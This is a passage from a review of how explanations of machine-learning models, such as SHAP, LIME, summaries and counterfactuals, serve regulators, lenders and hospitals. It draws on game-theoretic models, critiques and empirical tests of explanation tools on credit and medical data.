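| US health: FDA transparency principles | Manufacturer to users | Purpose, performance, limits and any available logic | In part | Not binding |
| US health: HTI-1 source attributes | Developer to users of the record system | Purpose, data, inputs and testing | No | In force unless ONC finalises HTI-5 |
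| EU health: AI Act and medical devices | Provider to hospital | How to interpret and oversee the device | In part | From 2 August 2028; Article 86 mostly does not apply |
| EU energy: grid safety components | Provider to grid operator | How to interpret and oversee the system | In part | From 2 December 2027; Article 86 does not apply |
| British energy: Ofgem guidance | Energy company to those affected and to Ofgem | Explanation in proportion to risk | In part | Good practice |

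## Theory: what a regulator can learn from a summary of a model

A feature ranking leaves out most of what a complex model does. A regulator may still be able to use the ranking to change a lender's behaviour, if it covers the right features and the lender has to act on the result. Economists who assume that the regulator chooses the features and enforces the outcome find that allowing complex models with a short summary often serves the regulator better than banning them. Most critics of explanations expect the firm to choose what the summary shows, and they are much more pessimistic.

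### A game between a regulator and a lender

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats oversight as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the most accurate forecast of who will repay. The regulator has a slightly different goal, such as a smaller gap between ethnic groups or a score that stays accurate in a recession. The regulator sees only a summary based on a few features, because the model is too complex to take in or the lender keeps it secret.

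The regulator moves first, choosing the features and stating what the summary must show. The lender can then build any model whose summary meets those requirements. In the version that Blattner and colleagues solve, the summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on the chosen features. If past defaults are one of those features, for example, the summary shows how much lower the model scores people who have defaulted before. They mention SHAP and feature-importance scores as other partial descriptions of a model, but their proofs cover only the regression.

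Suppose the regulator fixes the weights of that regression at $\beta$. The lender's best response is

$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta+r(x),$$

where $x_S$ contains the features in the summary and a constant, and $r(x)$ is everything in the lender's preferred model that the regression does not capture. The lender obeys on the part that the regulator can see and does as it likes with the rest. It does not use the hidden part to win back what it lost, because the best $r(x)$ is the same whatever weights the regulator demands. That convenient result depends on assuming that the lender minimises the average squared error of its forecasts. A lender that cared only about profit at a particular approval cut-off might have more reason to adjust the hidden part. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for rules about approvals, but they do not prove them.

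### When a summary beats a simple model

The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only a linear regression on a few features. It could then read the whole model and dictate every weight, but the forecasts would be less accurate. According to the paper's main theorem, the regulator does better with a complex model and a summary if and only if

$$\min_{\beta}E\big[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big]\;<\;\min_{\beta}E\big[(f_R(x)-x_T'\beta)^2\big].$$

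$f_L$ is the lender's ideal model, $f_R$ is the regulator's, and $E$ averages over applicants. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the best summary on the features $S$ misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that the best simple model on the features $T$ cannot reproduce. So the regulator should accept a complex model when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model is.

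In one of the paper's examples, a lender knows whether each applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a home-equity line of credit, which lets them borrow against their house. People with a home-equity line repay more often than others in good times and less often in a recession, which is the case the regulator is worried about.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the theorem implies here. Half of the applicants have defaulted before and 30% have a home-equity line, and the two are unrelated. The lender and the regulator would both start from an 80% chance of repayment and subtract 20 percentage points for a past default. The lender adds 5 points for a home-equity line, whereas the regulator would subtract 5. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between each resulting score and the regulator's preferred score.

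| What the regulator does | Distance from its ideal score |
|---|---|
| Allows the complex model with no conditions | 5.5 points |
| Allows it, with a summary that covers past defaults | 4.6 points |
| Allows only a simple model based on past defaults | 2.3 points |
| Allows the complex model, with a summary that covers home-equity lines | 0 points |

A summary of how the model treats past defaults is accurate but nearly useless, because the two sides already agree on that subject. It helps a little only because the regulator can also correct the average score, and the regulator would do better to ban complex models than to rely on it. A summary about home-equity lines, however, lets the regulator get exactly the model it wants.

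Sometimes the regulator needs no summary. Blattner and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys a diagnostic model from a vendor whose patients have a different mix of conditions. If the hospital and the vendor agree on how likely the disease is for any patient record, a flexible model that gets every type of patient right will suit both. A simple model would create a conflict, because it has to give one average answer for patients it cannot distinguish, and the right average differs between the two populations. The argument assumes plenty of data and that the vendor's patients include every type the hospital sees, so a hospital that treats many patients of a kind the vendor rarely saw can't rely on it.

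### Aiming the summary at the disagreement

Most explanation tools would have picked past defaults in that example. They select the features that account for most of the variation in the model's output, and a past default moves the score by 20 points, while a home-equity line moves it by 5. Blattner and colleagues call this type of summary "agnostic" because it is chosen without any information about the dispute. They prove that the regulator should instead choose the features that best predict the difference $f_L-f_R$.

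If the dispute is about disparate impact, that difference has a simple form. Let $g(x)$ be the share of majority-group members among people with record $x$, let $\bar g$ be their share among all applicants, and let $\lambda$ be the weight that the regulator gives to the gap in average scores. The regulator's ideal model is then

$$f_R(x)=f_L(x)-\frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\,\bigl(g(x)-\bar g\bigr).$$

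The regulator would lower the scores of people whose records are typical of the majority and raise the others, in proportion to how typical each record is. The disagreement is therefore entirely about how strongly a record indicates group membership. The best summary covers the features that predict a person's group, even if they barely help predict repayment.

When the regulator knows which group each person belongs to, the best summary is the average score of each group, not a list of features. This is an outcome audit, and it lets the regulator leave everything else to the lender. The strongest theoretical argument for targeted summaries therefore supports a feature list only when the lender lacks data on group membership or the law bars the lender from using such data.

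### The test on credit-bureau files

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender in their test used boosted trees and 518 variables to predict who would repay over the next two years, and it approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. They inferred from names and addresses that about 20% of the people belonged to a minority. Each summary covered five features, and each simple model was a linear regression on five features. They measured the results on files not used for training.

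| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, lender's free choice | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice of weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice of weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

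These figures are from the results table of the May 2024 version. In its introduction, Blattner and colleagues write that a very simple model reduces the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but their table shows the gap falling *to* 1.0 points, or to 1.8 if the lender sets the weights. A simple model therefore removed most of the 4.5-point gap, and the comparison is closer than the introduction suggests.

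The main drawback of the simple models is that they are less accurate, though by some measures they can be fairer. The regulator's simple model leaves a gap of 3.5 points in the average score, compared with 4.0 for the complex model with a targeted summary. The gap in scores matters too, because lenders use scores to set the terms of a loan as well as to approve it.

Targeting accounts for less of the improvement than one might expect from the theory. The general summary, which mostly covered late payments and debts in collection, alone reduced the approval gap from 4.5 points to 0.9. The targeted summary kept two of the five features and replaced the rest with ones more informative about access to credit, such as a person's average card limit. This closed the remaining gap with almost no further loss of accuracy.

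In the test, the regulator orders the lender to change its model until the summary has the required weights. Disclosure alone would have achieved none of these results. For example, in the general summary of the lender's preferred model, the share of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent had a weight of 0.256, and the regulator required 0.143. To find that target, the regulator must first build and summarise its own ideal model. This requires data much like the lender's, some way of knowing people's ethnicity, and staff who can train boosted trees. A regulator with all of that could also run the lender's model on its own data and compare the groups directly.

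The regulator also needs legal power. Without the effects test, it has no obvious basis in Regulation B for ordering a card lender to narrow an unintended gap.

In another test, the regulator worried about recessions. The researchers added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. The general and targeted summaries did almost equally well, with squared errors in bad times of 0.1564 and 0.1555, compared with 0.1778 for the lender's free choice. The same signs of past trouble predicted both ordinary defaults and defaults in the recession, so the general summary happened to include the information the regulator needed.

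Blattner and colleagues conclude that regulator and lender are both better off with a complex model and a summary. For the lender, this is true only if the alternative is a simple model that the regulator dictates. The lender gives the bad state a weight of 20%. Applying that weight to the figures in their table gives an average error of about 0.130 for the complex model with a general summary, 0.142 for the regulator's simple model, and 0.123 for a simple model that the lender chooses itself. A lender with that last option would prefer it.

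### The case for a model that people can read

The best-known case against explaining black boxes is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model, and that any other explanation is wrong about some people, without its reader being able to tell which ones. Rudin also rejects the idea that black boxes are generally more accurate, at least on tables of meaningful features, and opposes using one for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

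If Rudin is right about accuracy and a simple model can nearly reproduce the regulator's ideal, the right side of the theorem's inequality is close to zero. A complex model is then worth allowing only if a summary captures almost all of the disagreement. So the two camps differ largely over the empirical question of how much accuracy a readable model loses. The comparison by Baesens and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the data.

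The credit-bureau data give Rudin some support. In the July 2023 version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues report that an ordinary linear model on all 518 variables scored an AUC of 0.860, against 0.867 for boosted trees. Its squared error was 0.0959, much closer to the boosted trees' 0.0934 than to the five-feature model's 0.1103. A regression on a commercial credit score alone, which any lender could buy, had an error of 0.1031, so the five-feature model was a weak choice to represent simple models in the comparison.

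However, nobody can read 518 weights, especially when the variables overlap. In one of the paper's own regressions, two almost identical indicators of missing credit-card data have weights of about −89 and +89, which cancel out, so neither is meaningful by itself. Blattner and colleagues also repeated their main comparison with ten and twenty features, and the complex models still performed better. They did not test a scorecard built by hand by an experienced modeller from a few dozen well-chosen features, the sort of model many advocates of interpretability have in mind.

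In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen raise a different objection, which accuracy does not settle. They argue that explainable AI is presented as giving people the actual reasons for a decision, but instead gives them a rationalisation that another algorithm produced afterwards. They accept that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate and want policymakers to face that trade-off openly. Their objection is strongest for a refused applicant, who is legally entitled to specific reasons. It is weaker for the summaries in the credit-bureau test, which are not presented as anyone's reasons and which the regulator uses to change the model.

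In medicine, *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods cannot establish that a model is right about an individual patient, so an explanation may reassure a doctor without good grounds. The paper recommends rigorous validation, both on data like the developer's and on patients from elsewhere, and advises against making explanations compulsory. It does not conclude that hospitals should use only interpretable models. The hospital example in the economic theory leads to much the same advice. If vendor and hospital agree about what counts as a correct prediction, the hospital needs evidence that the model is accurate for its own patients, and a list of features adds little.

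### When the firm does the explaining

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on what the person giving it wants. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast cooperative settings with adversarial ones. Developers who debug their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A company that makes skin-cancer software and the doctors who work with it want the same, to a degree. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use the explanation to argue that the refusal was discriminatory, so it has a strong incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

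The bank can do this without saying anything false, because there is no single correct explanation. For instance, Regulation B's two official comparisons can produce different main reasons for the same applicant. A bank with a complex model can also choose among LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and their settings.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside examiner can fix this by testing the explanation. An examiner with little access can at best confirm that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with more access would usually do better to test the decisions directly and ignore the explanation. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the bank any discretion has to forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model. Their argument is about explanations of individual decisions, so it does not apply as it stands to a regression that describes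 a whole model on terms the regulator has set.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that choosing which reasons to give gives a lender power, even when it means well. Suppose an applicant could get the loan either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant would do better to wait. If the applicant can move to a better-paid job right away, income looks like the more useful reason to give, but changing jobs resets the length of employment and may lead to another refusal.

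The lender cannot know which reason will help the applicant without learning much more about the applicant's life. So it guesses, intrudes on the applicant's privacy, or picks the reason that suits its own interests. Barocas and colleagues note that giving people more reasons, or letting them try out changes for themselves, would reduce the lender's power to choose what they learn. But enough answers would eventually reveal the model, so firms that want to keep it secret are unlikely to offer that much.

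In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor could catch a firm that chose its explanations selectively. In their fictional example, a lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It does not tell her that she would also have got it if her file had described her as a man. The lender's stated rule favours explanations that change fewer features, so the lender should have given her the second explanation.

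They considered auditors who see only the explanations, those who see part of the procedure that generated them, and those who see all of it. Even auditors with full access often couldn't detect deliberate selection of explanations, because reasonable choices of method and settings already make explanations differ so much that it does not stand out statistically. These results apply to counterfactuals, the form of explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested might be enough under the GDPR, and not to feature rankings. They advise regulators to rely less on detection and more on standard, reproducible procedures.

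### Whether applicants gain from fuller explanations

Even honest explanations may not leave borrowers better off. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms that sell an AI-based product such as a loan. Each firm chooses how much to explain, then its product's quality, then its price. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and about explanations. A policymaker can require a given level of explanation, make that level optional, or leave the market alone.

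In the model, requiring explanations often makes society better off, but requiring *full* explanations can leave firms and consumers worse off. This is partly because explanations are one way the firms can differ. If the policymaker lets them choose, one firm can offer explanations and the other not, which suits customers with different tastes and helps the firms avoid a price war. Explanations also make the product more valuable to customers, so firms can charge more for it.

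This finding is about prices and product variety, so it is only a weak argument against using explanations in oversight. The model contains no regulator who learns about bias from an explanation and no applicant who uses one to overturn a wrongful refusal. Mohammadi and colleagues use "fairness" to mean that different groups of customers benefit equally from the explanations, not that the lending decisions are fair. They also leave out people using explanations to manipulate the system.

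*When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that telling people how an algorithm judges them is risky when three conditions hold: they have strong incentives to game it, they can work out how inputs affect the result, and the algorithm measures something other than the outcome that matters. Credit scoring meets all three. The essay recommends letting regulators see how the algorithm works without requiring the firm to publish its criteria. The summaries in the Blattner model also go to the regulator and not to borrowers.

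### Who chooses the summary

The favourable theory assumes that the regulator is in charge, while the criticisms assume that the firm is. In the game, the regulator chooses the features, sets the required weights and can stop the lender from using a model that doesn't comply. Bordt et al. and Barocas et al. assume that the firm chooses what to disclose and that the reader can only accept or reject it.

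In the home-equity example, if the lender chooses the summary, it can accurately describe how its model treats past defaults, which nobody disputes. The regulator will find nothing to object to, and every home-equity line will still add 5 points. The lender will not have manipulated anything, and most standard tools would describe the same part of the model by default.

If the regulator chooses the summary, the argument from ambiguity is much weaker. A linear regression of a given model's predictions on five named features, over a given set of records, has only one answer as long as none of the features duplicates another, so the lender can't choose among methods or baselines. The regulator still has to make sure that the lender summarised the model it uses, on records that resemble its real applicants. If the regulator misjudges where the disagreement lies, it will ask about the wrong features,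 and the result will be the same as if the lender had chosen.

Current rules mostly match what the critics assume. Regulation B leaves the choice of method largely to the lender, and Article 13 of the AI Act does not call for a regulator to name the features or set their weights. The credit-bureau test is therefore evidence for a kind of regulation that these laws do not provide, and it provides little evidence about the explanations lenders produce today.

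### What detection and access can restore

Researchers have shown that a firm can make explanations that hide a model's bias, a practice called fairwashing. Hinns and colleagues review ways for auditors to detect it. When the explanation is a simple stand-in for the black box, an auditor can check whether it copies the black box equally well for every group. A large difference is suspicious, but an honest firm can also fail this test, because any imperfect stand-in will fit some groups worse than others. An auditor can also build other stand-ins that copy the model about as faithfully and see how fair each one looks. If some look fair and others do not, the firm had room to pick a flattering one. No method eliminates fairwashing in general.

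An auditor who can run the lender's model can learn much more. The auditor could submit the refused woman's file twice, changing only the gender, and would see the decision flip regardless of which explanation the lender had given her. This test misses proxies. To find them, the auditor would run the model on a large set of applicants whose group is known or estimated and compare the approval rates. In the credit-bureau data, that comparison alone reveals the 4.5-point gap.

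A targeted summary can then help the auditor trace the gap to particular features. In the credit-bureau test, it would have pointed the auditor to card limits, which were not among the top five features ranked by overall importance.

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) argue in *Regulating Algorithms* that regulators should examine a model after the firm has trained it and before the firm uses it. Earlier rules, such as a ban on certain inputs, are rigid because nobody yet knows what the model will do with the rest of the data. Later penalties for defaults or disparities punish lenders for bad luck as well as bad decisions, since a lender does not control the economy or who applies. A trained model is the lender's own work, and the regulator can test it before it has harmed anyone. Regulators cannot examine human loan officers this way, because no one can write down in advance how they will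 decide every case.

The drawback is that this costs far more than counting refusals after the fact, since an examiner may need the training data as well as the model. Gillis and colleagues suggest that a regulator short of money could set a standard for the trained model but check it only if something goes wrong later. Lenders would then have to keep old models and their training data so that the regulator could examine them.

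## Tests of explanation tools against a known answer

An auditor who can run a lender's model can also test the tool that explains it. Researchers usually build or choose a model for which they know which features determine the output, run the tool on it, and compare the tool's ranking with those features. The known answer can be either the process that produced the data or the calculation the model performs, and a tool can get one right and the other wrong. With real borrowers' files and a model of several hundred features, researchers know neither, but they can still check whether the top-ranked features account for the model's decisions better than features picked at random.

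### A simulation with correlated features

In a simulation published in June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the true order of importance was known from the weights. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, and a smaller number were stronger. Many real credit-risk datasets have a similar pattern.

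On each dataset they fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction moves as one feature varies. They repeated the whole exercise 500 times and scored each ranking with Spearman's coefficient,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

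where $d_i$ is the number of places by which feature $i$ is out of position and $n$ is the number of features. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If the most important of ten features dropped to last place and the other nine each moved up one, the score would be 0.45.

With independent features, all four methods scored close to 1 with little variation. With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some scores were negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect rose into the top places. A lender has one dataset rather than 500, so it can't tell whether its ranking is one of the bad ones.

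The cause is less clear from the simulation. The median correlation was 0.20, but some pairs of features could have been much more strongly correlated, and those pairs may have caused most of the errors. Cickovic and Serafino also scored the tools against the weights that generated the data, whereas a tool describes the model fitted to the data. A linear regression with 50,000 rows should recover the true weights closely, unless the noise is heavy or some features nearly duplicate others, so errors in ranking that model's features would come mostly from the tool. A random forest spreads its splits among correlated features, so its use of the features can differ from the true weights. A ranking could therefore describe the forest accurately and still get a low score.

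These results should worry a validator who wants to know if a model has learned what really causes default, whether the fault lies in the model or the tool. The simulation is less relevant to the notice a lender sends a refused applicant, because it doesn't measure how well the tools identify the factors that the lender's model used.

### Two identical columns

An extreme case of correlation shows how much the data and the model can differ. Suppose a lender's table has two late-payment columns, copied from two databases, with the same values for every applicant. Three models predict default risk as follows.

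- Model 1 starts at 10% and adds 10 points for each late payment in the first column.
- Model 2 does the same with the second column.
- Model 3 adds 5 points for each late payment in either column.

An applicant with three late payments has a 40% risk under all three models. The average applicant has one late payment and a 20% risk, so SHAP divides the difference of 20 percentage points among the features.

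| Model | SHAP share of first column | SHAP share of second column | Risk if someone corrects only the first column to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 40% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 25% |

The three models make the same prediction for every applicant in the table, but their explanations differ, and each is correct for its own model. No amount of data in which the columns agree could show which one "really" matters. The difference matters in practice only when the columns disagree, for example after an applicant has an error corrected in one database.

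Two overlapping features can also both get low permutation importance. In a model fitted by least squares, shuffling a column adds squared error in proportion to the square of that column's weight. Shuffling either column in Model 3 therefore adds only a quarter as much error as shuffling the first column in Model 1, although late payments matter equally in both models.

A variant called conditional SHAP accounts for correlations. When only one column is known, it infers the other, so knowing either one moves the prediction from 20% to 40%. Each column gets 10 points in all three models, even a column that the model never uses. These scores describe the data reasonably well but describe Model 1 poorly. Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP largely impractical for routine use because it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together.

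### Telling equally accurate models apart

Researchers call a group of models with similar predictions a Rashomon set. A bank choosing among such models might hope that explanations would reveal which one relies on something it shouldn't. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that the usual way of scoring explanations against a fixed answer makes this harder. If one model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a similar model gives them 0.5 and 0.3, a measure based on rank order, such as Spearman's coefficient, which they criticise, gives the same explanation the same score for both.

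Explanation tools can also disagree with each other. When a neural network classified one patient as diabetic, SHAP and LIME both ranked blood glucose highly. But SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME counted it as evidence for diabetes.

Their alternative, AXE, needs no known answer. It takes the top features in an explanation and finds the real records closest to the applicant on those features alone. If the explanation lists the right features, the model's decisions on those records should predict its decision on the applicant, and AXE checks whether they do.

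Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that used race or gender to make decisions but were built to hide this from SHAP or LIME. AXE scored the true explanation above the decoys in all ten comparisons. On one German credit model, for instance, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. Two older measures, based on how much the prediction changes when features are altered, did worse; one failed in three of the ten comparisons and the other in seven.

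The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, so the experiment tested whether AXE could identify a true explanation, not whether SHAP or LIME would produce one. The model's inputs also included the race or gender column. AXE would not help with the two identical late-payment columns, because it finds the same nearest records whichever column it uses. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to differ when models work differently inside, but also to be unaffected by behaviour on records that do not occur in real data. An explanation cannot meet both requirements when the columns are identical.

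### Vendor tools on real credit files

The largest test on credit data came from FinRegLab and Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial tools from seven companies and free tools that the researchers ran themselves. Blattner and Jann Spiess, who led the study with FinRegLab's staff, also worked on the theory of targeted summaries. The researchers gave the companies four models trained on credit-bureau files. The logistic regression and small neural network used few features, while the boosted-tree model and larger neural network used 652.

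For the part on adverse action notices, tools from five companies and four free tools had to pick four reasons for refusing each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeded the 10% cut-off for approval. The team did not know the true reasons, so it tested the chosen ones indirectly, in two ways. It looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four chosen features, and checked whether the model refused that person too. If the model often accepted such applicants, something other than the four features must have mattered. The team also changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

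These are the averages for the two complex models.

| How the tool chose four reasons | Look-alikes whom the model accepted | Change in predicted risk | Applicants who then passed | Reasons in common between two such tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% | 1.8 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% | 0.3 of 4 |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% | not reported |

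SHAP did well on this test, but only when the tools ranked features by how much each one *raised* the applicant's risk. LIME did little better than chance. Two tools ranked features by absolute size, and with one of these the model accepted 24% of the look-alikes. A ranking by absolute size can include features that counted strongly in the applicant's favour, which make no sense as reasons for refusal. A lender could make this mistake with one line of code, and a regulator who heard only that the lender "uses SHAP" would not know.

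The gap was smaller for the logistic regression. The model accepted 18% of the look-alikes for LIME and 8% for the SHAP tools as a group, and LIME's features moved the predicted risk further than SHAP's did. LIME approximates a model with a linear one, which is easier when the model is already close to linear. The commercial tools were no better or worse overall than the free ones.

Even good tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two tools that both used positive SHAP values shared fewer than two of their four reasons on average. The white paper says that most of the disagreement among good tools disappears once related features count as the same, but its tables support this only for very broad groups. With 14 categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, the overlap rose from 1.8 reasons to 2.3. It reached 3.1 with only four categories, based on the type of loan, but tools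 will often agree by chance when there are so few. Two lenders with the same model and equally good software could therefore send the same applicant letters that give quite different reasons.

Some tools beat chance by a wide margin in the tests, but the tests can't show that any tool found the most important reasons. The data provider also required the team to hide many feature names, so nobody could test the last step, in which a lender turns features into the wording of a notice.

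### Reasons that cannot change the outcome

Improving the four best reasons was enough for only 13% of refused applicants to qualify, partly because many were far from the cut-off and partly because each of the 652 features has a small effect. The companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic way to qualify within a year. On the boosted-tree model, their suggestions worked for an average of 36% of applicants and involved an average of 62 changes per person. With the most successful tool, 98% qualified, with 235 changes each.

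Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured directly whether the listed reasons could help. Their score for a feature is the share of possible changes to it, with the applicant's other details moving only where they must, that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x'\in R_j(x)}\mathbf 1\,[f(x')=\text{approve}],$$

where $R_j(x)$ is the set of records that applicant $x$ could reach by changing feature $j$. In their small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. Going down to two loans or none would bring approval, but going down to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0, because nobody can change it at will.

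The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four top features for every refused applicant. The table gives percentages of all refused applicants.

| Dataset and model | Could qualify by changing one feature | SHAP list included such a feature | LIME list included such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, logistic regression | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
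| Home-equity credit, boosted trees | 25.3 | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0 | 56.7 | 58.2 |

Cheon and colleagues emphasise that 77.3% of the SHAP lists for the home-equity regression contained no feature that could change the result on its own. That figure slightly overstates SHAP's failings, because about 59% of those applicants either had to change several features together or could not qualify at all, so no list of single features could have helped them. Among the 41% whom one change could have helped, SHAP listed a useful feature for just over half. On the German data it almost never did, and applicants could not change most of the features there. Leaving those features out of the lists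 raised SHAP's figure on the German regression from zero to 34.9%.

Knowing the right feature may still not be enough. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could qualify through a change in income only by earning at least $581 less. A feature list does not show either pattern. Both matter to the applicants, but they should worry a supervisor more, because a sound credit model does not reward people for earning less.

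These results weaken the claim that feature lists help people do better next time, but they don't make the lists false. "Age of oldest account" can be the true reason for a refusal even if the applicant can do nothing about it, and Regulation B requires true reasons, whether or not they are useful. A counterfactual of the kind the EU's Court of Justice suggested is better suited to helping people improve their chances.

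### What the impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP can fail at this task for a mathematical reason as well as a practical one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered someone who reads an explanation and tries to infer how the model behaves near one applicant. Would the risk fall, for example, if the applicant used slightly less credit? The theorem applies under these conditions:

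- The explanation method is *complete*, so the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline such as the average prediction.
- The method is *linear*, so the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations.
- The class of possible models is rich enough for a model to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily qualify.

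SHAP meets the first two conditions. Under all three, any rule for reading the behaviour off the feature's share satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Sensitivity here is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often it rules the behaviour out when it is absent. Each is taken for the model in the class where that rate is lowest. A person who ignores the explanation and answers "yes" at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which also add up to 1.

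Suppose that two models use a single feature, card use, and each puts an applicant's risk at 40% and the average risk at 20%. Completeness requires card use to receive the full 20-point difference in both. In one model, cutting card use by a tenth brings the applicant's risk below the cut-off. In the other, the risk stays at 40% until the applicant has paid off nearly everything. The 20 points compare the applicant with other people and don't show how the risk would respond to a small change in card use. Cheon and colleagues cite the theorem paper for this same weakness, that equally responsive features can receive different scores.

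The theorem concerns what SHAP can guarantee, so SHAP may still beat guessing on the models that lenders build, and it clearly beat random choice in the FinRegLab tests. The theorem does not cover LIME, whose weights need not add up to the prediction, or plain linear regression, which behaves the same way everywhere. For a regulator, the main lesson is that an explanation tool that performs well on one model may not perform well on the next. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model repeatedly on altered records can answer a specific question better than a general-purpose explanation can. The responsiveness score uses this approach.

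### Cues that nobody suspects

The patient ID number in Ribeiro and colleagues' example has its own column with a recognisable name, but a misleading cue in a scan may be a faint mark or a difference in sharpness.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in sets of images, including hand X-rays. They trained models that demonstrably relied on the cues, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. They tested three kinds of explanation: maps of the influential parts of an image, measures of how sensitive a model is to a chosen concept, and lists of the training images that most affected a prediction.

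The methods did not reliably reveal the planted cue to a user who didn't already know what to look for. They did worst with cues such as a blurred background, which give a map of influential regions no distinct object to highlight. These maps also sometimes highlighted a planted cue that the model did not rely on, so a hospital could reject a sound model because of a misleading map.

Flaws are somewhat easier to spot in models that use tables, because a reviewer can read the column names. Even so, the result weakens the best argument for explanations in medicine, which is that they reveal flaws nobody thought to test for. If a hospital suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, it can remove the cue from the images and see whether the predictions change. If it has no suspicion, it has a better chance of finding the problem by testing the model on patients from elsewhere, as Ghassemi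 and colleagues recommended. A model that relies on one clinic's scanner marks will usually do worse where those marks are missing.

### A proxy with an accurate explanation

A feature-importance ranking can be correct and still leave an auditor unaware of a large disparity. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who lives in the north district of a town and refuses everyone in the south. The data also records whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B, but the model ignores that column.

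| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Live in the north, approved | 70 | 30 |
| Live in the south, refused | 30 | 70 |
| SHAP share of district for each refused applicant | −50 points | −50 points |
| SHAP share of group membership | 0 | 0 |

Half of all applicants get a loan, so each refusal is 50 percentage points below the average, and SHAP attributes all 50 to the applicant's district. Every refused applicant therefore gets the same reason, and it is correct. SHAP gives group membership a score of zero, and so does permutation importance, because shuffling the group column changes no decisions. Yet the model approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, because district is a proxy for group. The zero scores show that the model doesn't use the group column, but an auditor who took them as proof of equal treatment would miss the gap in approval rates.

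To see the gap, the auditor must add each applicant's group, recorded or estimated, and count approvals separately. The usual benchmark, statistical parity, is defined in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as equal rates of favourable predictions:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b).$$

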